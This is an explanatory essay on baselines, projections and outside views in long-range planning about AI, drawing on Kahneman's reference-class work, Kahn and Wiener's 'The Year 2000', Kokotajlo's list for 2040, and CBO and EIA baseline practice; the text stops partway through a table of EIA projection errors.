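# Fixed near-term baselines as outside views in long-range scenario planning about AI

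## What a baseline is and what an outside view is

Long-range scenario planning means weighing present decisions against descriptions of the world ten or more years ahead. Some planners who study the effects of AI start with a baseline, a description that sets aside the most dramatic possibilities for AI. They extend the trends they expect to last, in population, public debt or the price of energy, ten to twenty-five years ahead. Then they ask how AI would change the result. Some planners also regard a baseline as an "outside view", a term from the psychology of judgment for a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Whether it is one depends on how the two terms are defined.

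An official in Washington might have to decide in 2026 whether the federal government should set up a fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI in the 2040s. She could not put the decision off, because such a fund collects money for years before it pays any out. Early choices also narrow later ones, which climate researchers call lock-in. In the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the term covers institutions and investments as well as infrastructure.

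Before she can say much about AI, the official needs some idea of what the 2040s would look like without it. She can start with projections from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with budget analysis. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO director Swagel (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, and to 175 percent over the following two decades. The CBO also expects net interest to rise from 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.6 percent in 2036. It expects employers to add about 44,000 jobs a month from 2028 to 2036, fewer than in recent years, partly because the population is ageing.

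A government with debts of that size has less room to borrow when claims on the fund arrive. Slow job growth in the 2030s would be poor evidence that AI had taken the jobs, since CBO expects slow growth anyway. An official who started from AI rather than from the baseline could easily attribute the effects of ageing to AI. The baseline is not entirely independent of AI, though, because CBO's economists already include some faster productivity growth from the spread of generative AI.

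### Baselines, projections and forecasts

A baseline is a description of the world at a fixed future date that assumes present trends and policies continue. Planners use it as a reference for other scenarios. Examples include CBO's picture of 2036 and an informal list of technologies likely to exist by 2040 even if AI never becomes very powerful. A statement's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a claim made in 2026 about 2036 has a horizon of ten years. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, defines "long-range" as starting at ten years.

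A projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. CBO's baseline is a projection. CBO (2021) told an audience that it is "not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes", since those depend on what Congress does next. Swagel reports that CBO raised its projected deficits by $4.7 trillion because of the 2025 reconciliation act. That revision does not count against the January 2025 projection, which covered only what would happen under the laws then in force.

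One document can contain both kinds of statement. In an older paper, CBO called its economic outlook for the first two years a forecast and its outlook for the remaining eight a projection. Climate researchers make the same distinction, and IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" used to show what emissions would be without further policy. A projection can easily become a prediction by accident. According to a World Bank glossary, this happens when someone calls the projection "most likely".

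A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if some stated event does or does not occur. Suppose the official thinks that debt will pass 115 percent of GDP by 2036 with probability 0.8 if Congress leaves the main laws alone, and with probability 0.5 if Congress changes them. Those are two conditional forecasts. To get a plain forecast she must also say how likely each condition is. If she gives unchanged laws a chance of only 0.1, the answer is

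0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.

If she had treated the baseline as a forecast, she would have said 0.8. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this kind of error "conditionality" in *Intuitive Prediction*. They observed that experts who estimate a firm's revenue typically assume normal conditions and leave out war, depression or sabotage, so their probabilities cover only part of the real uncertainty.

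A baseline method, which is different from a baseline, is a simple forecasting rule, such as "no change" or a straight trend line, against which people score other forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains that this is needed because a forecaster can build a good record by predicting only easy things, such as that world population in ten years will exceed five billion. Applying a crude rule to the same questions shows how easy they were. Where each question has a fixed set of possible answers, random guessing, which Muehlhauser calls a null model, can serve the same purpose.

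The debt figures show the difference. Debt stood at 99.4 percent of GDP in 2025, and CBO puts it at 100.6 percent in 2026. For 2036, the "no change" rule gives 100.6 percent, a straight line through the two points gives 112.6, and CBO's baseline gives 120.2. If the true figure turned out to be 118, CBO's number, treated as a forecast, would miss by about 2 points, the straight line by about 5 and "no change" by about 17, so CBO's work would have improved accuracy somewhat. If the true figure were 110, the straight line would be closest. The official plans against CBO's baseline and uses the baseline method only afterwards, to check whether CBO's effort was worthwhile.

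"Baseline" also has other senses. Climate scientists often use it for a past period from which they measure warming, commonly 1850–1900 in the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*. Kahneman's "baseline prediction", which is close to the outside view, is the guess one makes about a case knowing only its category. If all one knows about a woman is that she lives in New York, the baseline prediction of her height is the average for women there.

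### The textbook team

In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write on a slip of paper how many months the team still needed to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months (Kahneman and Lovallo 1993, *Timid choices and bold forecasts*; passage reprinted at length in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*).

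He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to picture them at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished, and he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated his own team, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later, more than three times as long as the longest estimate on the slips. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that nobody ever used the textbook.

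The estimates on the slips of paper were inside views, forecasts made by reasoning through the causes and details of the particular case. The expert's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, ignoring the details of the case at hand. Those similar cases, here the other curriculum teams, are the reference class. The expert had written an optimistic estimate like everyone else, even though he knew how the other teams had fared. He had not connected that history with his own team.

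Kahneman gives two reasons why the team's knowledge of the details misled it. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the later ones, and nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that delayed the work. Kahneman and Tversky had made the general argument in 1977. A plan succeeds on time only if nothing goes wrong, and when many things could go wrong, the chance that at least one does can be high even if each is unlikely. With ten independent hazards of 5 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The histories of comparable projects already include such mishaps, whether or not anyone can name them.

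The story is weak evidence because it concerns one project and its statistics came from one man's memory. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke, and relies instead on the general argument that a well-chosen reference class at least shows roughly where the answer lies.

A baseline that extends a trend from the case at hand is not yet an outside view in Kahneman and Lovallo's sense. The team did the same thing when it estimated from its own early chapters, and Kahneman and Lovallo write that the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". The official who extrapolates past debt figures comes closer to an outside view if she collects earlier ten-year extrapolations of public debt and adjusts her own by their typical error. Many writers now use "outside view" more loosely, as LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes, but the psychological argument depends on the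 narrow meaning.

### What makes a reference class usable

According to Flyvbjerg (2006) in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a usable reference class is broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough for its members to resemble the case in question. The forecaster needs trustworthy records of how those cases ended in order to arrange the outcomes as a distribution and place the new case within it.

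The two demands on the class, size and similarity, conflict. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, a publisher predicting a book's sales might look at all hardcover novels, books on the same topic or books by the same author. The widest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. The author's own books resemble the new one most, but there may be too few of them to show the full range of possible sales. The most obvious similarity is also not always the one that matters. In a case from Lovallo and Kahneman that Collins quotes in *The outside view*, a manager plans an olefin plant with a new processing technology. Chemical plants of any kind that used a new process may be a better guide than other olefin plants, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

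Knowledge of the particular case still counts, in proportion to how well such knowledge has predicted outcomes before. If *m* is the average of the class, *g* the forecaster's own guess and *r* the correlation between guesses of that kind and results, the corrected estimate is

*m* + *r*(*g* − *m*).

Say the publisher guesses 12,000 copies for a book in a category that averages 4,000. He believes he can tell which of two books will sell better 80 percent of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The estimate becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. With no predictive skill at all he should answer 4,000 for every book. (The film example in the later text that Collins quotes applies the correlation the wrong way round, so that a perfectly reliable guess would collapse into the average.)

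Taking an outside view requires records of outcomes, which are scarce for distant dates. Kahneman and Tversky say that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data, because the relevant outcomes are also in the future. They suggest starting from a different question that current data can answer. A forecaster in the 1970s who was asked for England's share of the world market in personal urban transport systems in 2000 could start with England's current shares across many advanced technologies, then adjust them for the long-term trend in its trade. This is workable, but it reintroduces a trend and depends on judgment about how far that trend will continue.

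A further difficulty is that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent, as Flyvbjerg, a strong advocate of it, concedes. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would be such an outcome for any class drawn from recent decades. Kahneman and Tversky's answer to the general complaint is that a fallible forecaster who tries to predict the rare exception will also predict many that never happen. This is persuasive for a publisher with hundreds of books, which would lose more money on the false alarms than on the missed best-seller, but much less so for a planner who faces one future in which the exception could matter more than everything else.

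### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 70 percent and seven occur, her stated probability matches the outcomes. She looks overconfident if only four occur and underconfident if all ten do. Judging anyone's calibration takes many more than ten forecasts, though, because even a forecaster whose 70 percent probabilities are exactly right will see exactly seven of ten independent events occur only about 27 percent of the time.

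A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about how any toss will land, which is why Muehlhauser wants a baseline method for comparison alongside the calibration score. He also found that past long-range forecasts rarely included probabilities, and without them calibration can't be judged. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they stated 50 percent confidence in each, but overconfident if they stated 90 percent.

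People tend to be overconfident. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, subjects gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside those ranges more than 25 percent of the time, rather than the expected 2 percent. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did far better, probably because they see similar patterns repeatedly and learn the result within a day. A planner working on the 2040s has no such repeated patterns or quick results to learn from.

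Sometimes even a rough probability may be impossible to estimate. Deep uncertainty means that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. The official would face it if one group of economists expected AI to raise wages, another expected it to lower them, and she had no accepted way to choose between their models.

### Four ways to proceed

Some planners start from a baseline, which means they use trends they trust to set a fixed background for the 2040s and then vary AI against it. They argue that much of the world changes slowly and that a common background lets people see which differences between scenarios come from AI.

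Others take their reference class from centuries or millennia of history instead of the last few decades. They consider the recent steady period too small a sample for judging whether growth or technology can change pace.

A third approach is to write the future year by year. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) did this in *What 2026 looks like* because, he argued, most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it. A planner who has to describe 2028 and 2029 before 2040 must work out how each year's changes affect the next.

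Planners who think the uncertainty is deep look for decisions that work tolerably well across many different futures, instead of using a single baseline. They would accept somewhat worse results in the future they consider most likely if that avoids disaster in one they did not expect.

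## The case for a fixed baseline one or two decades ahead

Planners built long-range baselines decades before AI was a practical concern. The best-known appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that later turned to the long-term future. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the book grew out of a commission on the year 2000 set up by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. At their first full session, the commission's members found that they needed "baselines for the future", a collection of likely and possible developments from which to start discussing policy, and they asked Kahn, a fellow member, to compile it.

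### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener explained their method in a 1967 article for *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They first listed thirteen long-running trends that they expected to continue, including population growth, urbanisation, rising affluence, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capacity for mass destruction. Then they sorted the major events of the century into two blocks of 33 years, starting in 1900 and 1933, to see which kinds of change had occurred together. Finally, they projected measurable quantities such as population, literacy and gross national product (GNP) to the year 2000, choosing continuations that fitted both the trends and the expectations of the time. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, meaning that it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility.

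This took more judgment than extending current trends. Kahn and Wiener reported that a "naive" projection, which did only that, gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000. They forecast 6.4 billion because they expected population growth to slow in most countries. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so their judgment reduced the error from 1.1 billion to 0.3 billion.

They turned the projection into a "Standard World" and added eight variations on it. In some, countries cooperated more, in some they turned inward, and in some there was more disorder, but all stayed fairly close to the original.

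Kahn and Wiener thought the Standard World might be the most probable single future and still be very improbable. If each of the thirteen trends has an independent 90 percent chance of continuing, the probability that all thirteen continue is 0.9^13, or about 25 percent. The probability that one particular trend breaks and the other twelve continue is 0.1 × 0.9^12, or about 2.8 percent. The Standard World is then nine times as likely as any one of these alternatives, but there is still about a 75 percent chance that at least one trend breaks.

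Kahn and Wiener also said openly that their projection excluded major wars, revolutions, depressions, new mass movements and an "economically dynamic China" growing by 10 percent a year. China did grow at close to that rate for the last two decades of the century. The Standard World also included the Soviet Union and East Germany in 2000. Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000* noted that Kahn and Wiener expected East Germany to have gained legitimacy by then, but it ceased to exist in 1990.

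The two 33-year blocks could have served as a small reference class. Both contained a world war and the fall or rise of great powers, and Kahn and Wiener admitted that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed. An outside view based on those two cases would have led them to expect another upheaval. Instead, they offered to bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the others. They might well have won, since there was no third world war and no second Great Depression. But they based the bet on an inside view of how stable the world had become by 1967.

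Kahn and Wiener meant the projection to give people something definite to argue with, and suggested that a sceptical reader could use it as a "norm for comparison and disagreement". Seven years later, in *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) described a new version as a "heuristic device" rather than a prediction, and warned that the margins of error would widen after the first decade. They added that they would not be surprised if events turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if they went roughly as written.

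### Choosing which trend to extend

Anyone who extends a trend must decide how much of the past to include. The Hudson Institute gives the example of a country whose economy has grown by 2 percent a year for a long time but by 6 percent a year over the last ten years. The analyst can extend either rate, or something in between, depending on why she thinks growth sped up. After twenty years, the economy would be 1.5 times its present size at 2 percent and 3.2 times at 6 percent.

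Kahn and Wiener gave more weight to the recent past. They put American GNP at $692 billion in 1965 and gave a range for 2000 from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in constant dollars, which implies growth of about 2.2 to 5 percent a year. Their best estimate was near the top of the range, but the American economy actually grew by a little over 3 percent a year. Kahn and Martel did something similar in 1974. World output had grown by about 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, and they thought growth might rise to 6 percent in the following decade, but it slowed.

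In both cases the range or the caveats were reasonable, but the central figure was based on an unusually good period. A planner in 2026 likewise has to judge whether recent years have been unusually good for AI investment or solar panel prices, which she can't determine from the trend alone.

### The record of the hundred innovations

The easiest part of *The Year 2000* to check is a list of one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by the end of the century. The list includes direct satellite broadcasts to homes, business use of computers, cheap video recorders, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

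Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate each item independently. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 simply wrong and 5 absurd. About 45 percent of the list had an average score of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

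The cut-off was fairly strict. If seven judges thought an innovation had arrived and gave it a 2, and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But an enthusiastic judge's 1 could offset a doubtful judge's 3, for an average of 2. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but rescoring seems unlikely to bring it close to the confidence that Kahn and Wiener expressed.

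In their article they wrote that these innovations would "almost certainly" occur. In the book they said that responsible opinion could be found to support a great likelihood for each item, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser suggests they may have meant either that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true, or that 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood", which he takes as perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. Even on the second, weaker reading, they should have expected at least 58 successes (90 × 0.65), but only about 45 came true.

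Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred innovations on the first list must have had a probability above 83 percent. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that Kahn and Wiener used their odds consistently, and they may not have.

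It is harder to tell whether the forecasts were any good. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so there is no baseline method to compare the forecasts with. Many entries were also vague. The judges agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides a rough comparison. It found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions about technology in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Kahn and Wiener's score therefore looks ordinary, though Wise scored different predictions by a different method.

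Albright grouped the items into nine technical fields, and accuracy varied widely between them. Three of the four best-rated items were about computing or communication: cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasting. The four worst were short-term human hibernation, long-term human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining, and cheap missile defence. Engineers in 1967 could already extend trends in computing and satellites, but there was no such trend for human hibernation. Using nuclear explosives for excavation also needed public consent, which a technical forecast could easily overlook.

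*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. This favours baselines that stay close to measured trends, and gives no support to baselines that include every invention someone finds plausible.

### A list for 2040

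In 2021 Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like* the same year, asked people interested in forecasting to help him describe 2040. He wanted developments that would probably happen even without very powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, and without an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. He was especially interested in developments that experts would find fairly uncontroversial or that could be predicted by extrapolating trends.

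He described this as the future one would be a fool not to plan for, and added that "plan for" does not mean "count on". Suppose the baseline includes far cheaper electricity for data centres in 2040, and the official with the fund for displaced workers thinks this is 80 percent likely. She should check that the fund could cope with the extra automation that cheap electricity would make affordable, but she should not set contributions so low that the fund would go bankrupt if electricity stayed expensive.

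Kokotajlo offered nineteen tentative entries. The table gives the yearly rates that five of them imply if each change is spread evenly over the 19 years from 2021 to 2040.

| Quantity | Change by 2040 | Implied change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of energy | 10 times cheaper | −11% |
| Price of computing for neural networks | 100 times cheaper | −22% |
| Computing used to train the largest models | 100,000 times GPT-3's | +83% |
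| Cost of lifting a kilogram into orbit | from about $1,000 to perhaps $50 | −15% |
| World GDP | a little under double | +3.4% |

The last row comes from taking "a bit less than twice" as 1.9 times. Over 19 years, that is a yearly growth factor of 1.9^(1/19) = 1.034, or about 3.4% a year. The world economy has grown at about that rate in recent decades, so the list combined very fast change in a few technologies with no change in the pace of overall growth.

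For the energy entry, Kokotajlo recalled that extending the trend in solar power costs made energy about 25 times cheaper, which he cut to 10 times to be conservative. The next two entries are connected. His largest reference point was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, the same money buys 100 times as much, and the remaining factor of 1,000 must come from developers spending more. He found it hard to imagine that nobody would spend a billion dollars on training a model by 2040.

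He also expected the biggest models to be 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. This fits the figure of 100,000 if developers train them on about 100 times as much data, because training compute grows roughly in proportion to model size times data. He expected models the size of GPT-3 to be cheap enough to run for free, and a billion people to talk every day to chatbots that were in most ways more engaging than the average human.

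In other entries, which were less tied to numbers, all cars would be electric, most people would own a virtual reality headset, and a robot that could load a dishwasher and climb stairs would cost under $50,000. Kokotajlo was unsure about self-driving cars and puzzled by delivery drones, which he thought should already have arrived.

Kokotajlo had some evidence for trusting trends. While working at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run development of AI, he had looked at technologies with a reputation for sudden leaps, and was surprised by how many of the leaps had fairly steady trends before and after them. He also correctly predicted that the power-to-weight ratio of engines would form a smooth trend over two hundred years. These earlier technology trends give trend extrapolation something like a reference class. They support the entries based on measured trends better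 than the entry on virtual reality headsets. Kokotajlo also put the list together from memory one evening, so the reference class did not constrain every entry equally.

### What the replies changed

Kokotajlo's list had almost nothing about population. One respondent added what may be the firmest predictions in the discussion. The respondent expected the worldwide average number of children per woman to fall below the replacement rate of about 2.1 by about 2040. World population would keep growing, but more slowly, and would probably peak after 2050. Rich countries would have more old people for each person of working age, and since pensions and health care already dominated their budgets, taxes would probably rise.

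The respondent described these as straightforward extrapolations of trends that had been quite predictable. He added that they did not need to be precise. A pandemic might shift some population figures by 10 percent for a decade without changing the general picture of 2040.

The same respondent expected treatments against ageing itself to be in development by 2040, with some already working in the laboratory. Widespread use of such treatments would upset the forecasts about old people and taxes, so he made those forecasts conditional on it not having happened. Stating this condition at least shows where the predictions conflict, which makes it a good answer to an old problem with baselines. At one of the sessions printed in Daedalus, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared several expert panels that RAND had surveyed. Most predicted a little more of whatever was already going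 on, but the science panel predicted startling advances, such as genetic control, that could reverse the trends the others had extended. A planner who puts both kinds of prediction into one baseline may be describing a world that contradicts itself.

Energy drew the most detailed criticism, much of it about demand. When energy gets cheaper, people use more of it, which pushes the price back up unless producers can easily supply more. One respondent therefore guessed that prices would fall by a factor of two or three instead of ten.

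A simple model shows what the two sides disagreed about. Let *s* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. Let *d* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their use in response to the same rise. If both stay constant and the cost of producing any given amount falls by a factor of *k*, the market price falls by a factor of

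*k*^(*s*/(*s* + *d*)).

When supply and demand respond equally, a tenfold fall in cost lowers the price by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). When supply responds very strongly, the price falls by nearly the full factor of ten. Kokotajlo took the second view, arguing that companies could keep adding solar panels almost without limit on empty, sunny land. His critic replied that land is scarce in crowded countries such as India and Japan, and that building enough wind and solar could strain supplies of metal. Another participant objected that people had long predicted metal shortages and had usually been wrong.

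A different objection concerned the parts of an electricity bill that have nothing to do with generation. One respondent put transmission at 13 percent of the cost of electricity and distribution at 31 percent. If a share *w* of the total cost becomes *k* times cheaper and the rest stays the same, the new total is

(1 − *w*) + *w*/*k*

of the old one. With generation at 56 percent and ten times cheaper, that comes to 0.44 + 0.056, or about half. Even free solar panels would leave a household paying 44 percent of what it paid before.

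Kokotajlo accepted the point and narrowed his entry, which also made it more useful for thinking about AI. He kept the tenfold fall for energy used to train and run large neural networks, because a company can build a data centre near its power supply, but became less confident about energy for houses.

Another respondent concluded from the argument that when one constraint eases by a factor of ten, others that nobody had noticed are likely to start binding, and it is not always obvious which. This is a serious problem for extending a trend over two decades. The solar trend describes the cost of panels at a time when panels were a large part of the cost of solar power. Once panels are cheap, the price depends on land, metal, wires and storage, which have trends of their own. The delivery drones may have been an early case. Someone who worked on them told Kokotajlo that 95 percent of the job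 was improving safety enough to satisfy regulators, which battery price trends would not have shown.

A few replies challenged the list as a whole. One put the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2040 at somewhere between 10 and 50 percent. Even a 10 percent chance is a strong reason not to count on the list. Another argued that a world without AGI in 2040 would probably be one in which investors had given up on very large models. About eighteen months later, Kokotajlo himself wrote that the assumption of no AGI looked increasingly unlikely.

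### Why planners fix the background

The strongest reason for using a baseline is that some important facts about the next 10 to 25 years are already largely settled. Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is alive in 2026. The official can therefore estimate how many people her fund might have to cover in the 2040s by counting people alive now and adjusting for deaths and migration. Buildings and institutions also change slowly. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission on the year 2000, thought rebuilding American cities took about 35 years.

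Bell expected the United States of 2000 to resemble the United States of 1967 more than it differed from it. In his view, the larger social changes usually came from existing things spreading to more people. For example, the share of young Americans who went to college rose from 14 percent in 1939 to 42 percent by the mid-1960s, without any new invention. A planner can observe the early stages of such a change and ask how far it is likely to go.

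Even population is only partly settled in advance. Roger Revelle, a scientist on the commission, recalled a 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It already had 190 million by 1965. The projection's organiser had warned that it held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but readers used the number and ignored the warning. The projection covered 55 years, and its error came mainly from births after 1935. A planner looking 20 years ahead can know the number of pensioners fairly well but the number of schoolchildren much less well, so she should fix some population figures and leave others open.

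A baseline is also not reliable merely because it predicts little change. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that things would stay the same and predictions that they would change. The argument for slow variables depends on knowing why a particular quantity changes slowly, as we do for the number of adults.

Writing the background down also exposes assumptions people did not know they were making. Before Kokotajlo published his list, one participant might have pictured 2040 with almost free electricity and another with electricity at half its present price, and they could have argued about the future of AI for hours without discovering this. With the figure of ten on the page, they would have found that they disagreed about how fast supply could grow and who pays for the wires, both of which people can look up. Kahn and Martel valued their own projection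 for the same reason, as a framework for "eliciting and structuring disagreements". A baseline can do this even when its numbers are wrong, if they are specific enough to dispute.

The third advantage is that every scenario uses the same date and background. Suppose two authors describe the world economy in 2040, and both believe that AI will add one percentage point to yearly growth from 2021 onwards. The first assumes background growth of 3.4 percent, so her economy is 1.9 times its 2021 size without AI and almost 2.3 times with it. The second assumes 2 percent, which gives 1.5 times without AI and 1.75 times with it. An official who compares the first author's scenario without AI (1.9) with the second author's scenario with AI (1.75) may conclude that AI makes the world poorer, even though the authors agree about AI and differ only in the background growth they chose.

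If both had used the same background, this confusion could not have happened. The background might still be wrong, so an official who cared about the size of the economy would need to try others. But within each one she could see what AI had added, and check whether her fund would stay solvent at 2 percent growth as well as at 3.4 percent.

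## Baselines as a standard of comparison in budget, energy and climate policy

Government agencies use baselines mainly to measure what a change would do. A baseline need not be likely to serve this purpose, as long as everyone measures from the same one. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley asked CBO how much smaller deficits would be if Congress cut noninterest spending to 18.3 percent of GDP, its average over the fifty years before the pandemic. CBO's baseline has that spending averaging 19.7 percent from 2027 to 2036. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), CBO estimated that the cut would save $5.6 trillion over the decade, before interest, and leave debt in 2036 at 106 percent of GDP instead of 120 percent. The saving is the gap of 1.4 percent of GDP applied to the decade's total output of roughly $400 trillion.

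Neither Grassley nor CBO had to believe that Congress would follow either path. Subtraction also removes some mistakes. Suppose spending without a policy will really be *b*, the agency's baseline is too high by *e*, and the policy adds a fixed amount *p*. The measured effect is

(*b* + *e* + *p*) − (*b* + *e*) = *p*,

so the error drops out. It does not drop out when the policy's effect depends on the quantity that the agency got wrong. If the policy costs a share *s* of *b*, the agency will measure *s*(*b* + *e*) and be out by *se*. How good a baseline has to be therefore depends on the policy.

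### Current law in the federal budget

CBO's economists first project the workforce, the stock of capital and productivity, which together determine potential output, or how much the country can produce. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential output grows by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Analysts then apply tax and spending laws to that economy to project the budget. For the February 2026 edition, CBO (2026) used cutoff dates of November 20, 2025 for trade policy and January 14, 2026 for budget laws. The main projections cover ten years, and an extended version covers thirty.

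A baseline that leaves the law unchanged still requires assumptions about spending that the law does not set. Congress votes on defence, transport and many other programmes every year, so no existing law fixes their budgets for 2036. CBO assumes that this spending rises with inflation for ten years and, after a transition, with GDP. As a result, it falls from 5.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.8 percent in 2036 in CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026). Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that such spending has shown no trend relative to GDP in recent decades. A current-law baseline can therefore include a fall in spending relative to GDP that Congress has not usually accepted.

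CBO warns that its baseline is not a budget forecast, but it does forecast the economy on which the baseline rests, and it gives ranges for that forecast. It puts a two-thirds chance on real growth in 2026 being between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. It puts the same chance on nominal growth averaging between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year over the twelve years to the end of 2036. At the top of that range, the economy in 2036 would be about a third larger than at the bottom.

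Two agencies can also project different outcomes from the same law. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, pays hospitals from a trust fund. CBO expects the fund to run out in 2040, twelve years earlier than in its previous estimate, while Medicare's trustees expected 2033. Most of the gap comes from different projections of cost per patient, which grew by 4.5 percent a year in 2000–2010, 0.6 percent in 2010–2020 and 3.6 percent in 2020–2024. Like Kahn and Wiener, both agencies had to choose which past period to extend. For 2024 to 2034, CBO projects growth of 3.5 percent a year, close to the latest period, while the trustees project 5.1 percent, closer to the first. After ten years, the trustees' figure for cost per patient is about 17 percent higher than CBO's.

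How accurate CBO's projections appear depends on how much of the error one attributes to policy changes. In its review of projections for the 2025 budget, CBO (2026) found that an updated version of its January 2025 revenue projection was $203 billion, or about 4 percent, too low compared with actual revenues of $5,235 billion. More than half of that error came from customs duties, which rose after President Trump imposed new tariffs in 2025. Without customs duties, the error was $89 billion. The January projection of the deficit was $101 billion too large with customs duties included and $13 billion too small without them.

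On average, CBO's past projections for the coming budget year have missed revenues by 6 percent, outlays by 3 percent and the deficit by 1.1 percent of GDP. These errors are moderate, but the horizon is little more than a year. CBO (2025) reviewed the first two and first five years of its economic forecasts since 1976 and compared them with forecasts by the administration and private economists. Even the five-year review covers only half the length of the baseline. Comparing CBO with other forecasters is also a different test from comparing it with a simple benchmark such as "no change", because forecasters all see much the same data and can all miss the same turning point.

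Critics of CBO's baseline object more often to the choice of current law than to the arithmetic. Suppose a tax cut worth $200 billion a year is due to expire after 2028, and Congress extends it to 2036. The extension costs $1.6 trillion under a current-law baseline but nothing under a current-policy baseline, which assumes that temporary measures continue. The government collects the same money either way. Senators argued over this choice in 2025, when the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. The choice also affects estimates of the fiscal adjustment needed. Gale and Auerbach (2026), in *The Fiscal Outlook*, put it at about $707 billion a year in today's economy and write that it would be larger under a current-policy baseline.

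So the claim that a baseline need not be likely has a limit. The two baselines differ in which decision they treat as the change, and comparing their accuracy can't settle which to use. A legislator should use the current-law baseline to see how the extension would change the law, and the current-policy baseline to see how it would change what households now pay.

### The energy reference case

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes a similar baseline called the Reference case in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Recent editions run to 2050. EIA's analysts feed paths for the oil price and GDP into a model of the energy system and keep current laws and regulations as they are, so a tax credit with an end date expires on that date. They also produce side cases with, for example, faster economic growth or more plentiful oil and gas. EIA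 warns in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) that its projections are "not statements of what will happen", only of what could happen under the stated assumptions.

An earlier review, EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review*, covers editions up to 2011. It reports the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, and the share of projections that were too high.

| Quantity | Average miss | Share of projections too high |
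|---|---|---|
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 33.3% | 20.5% |
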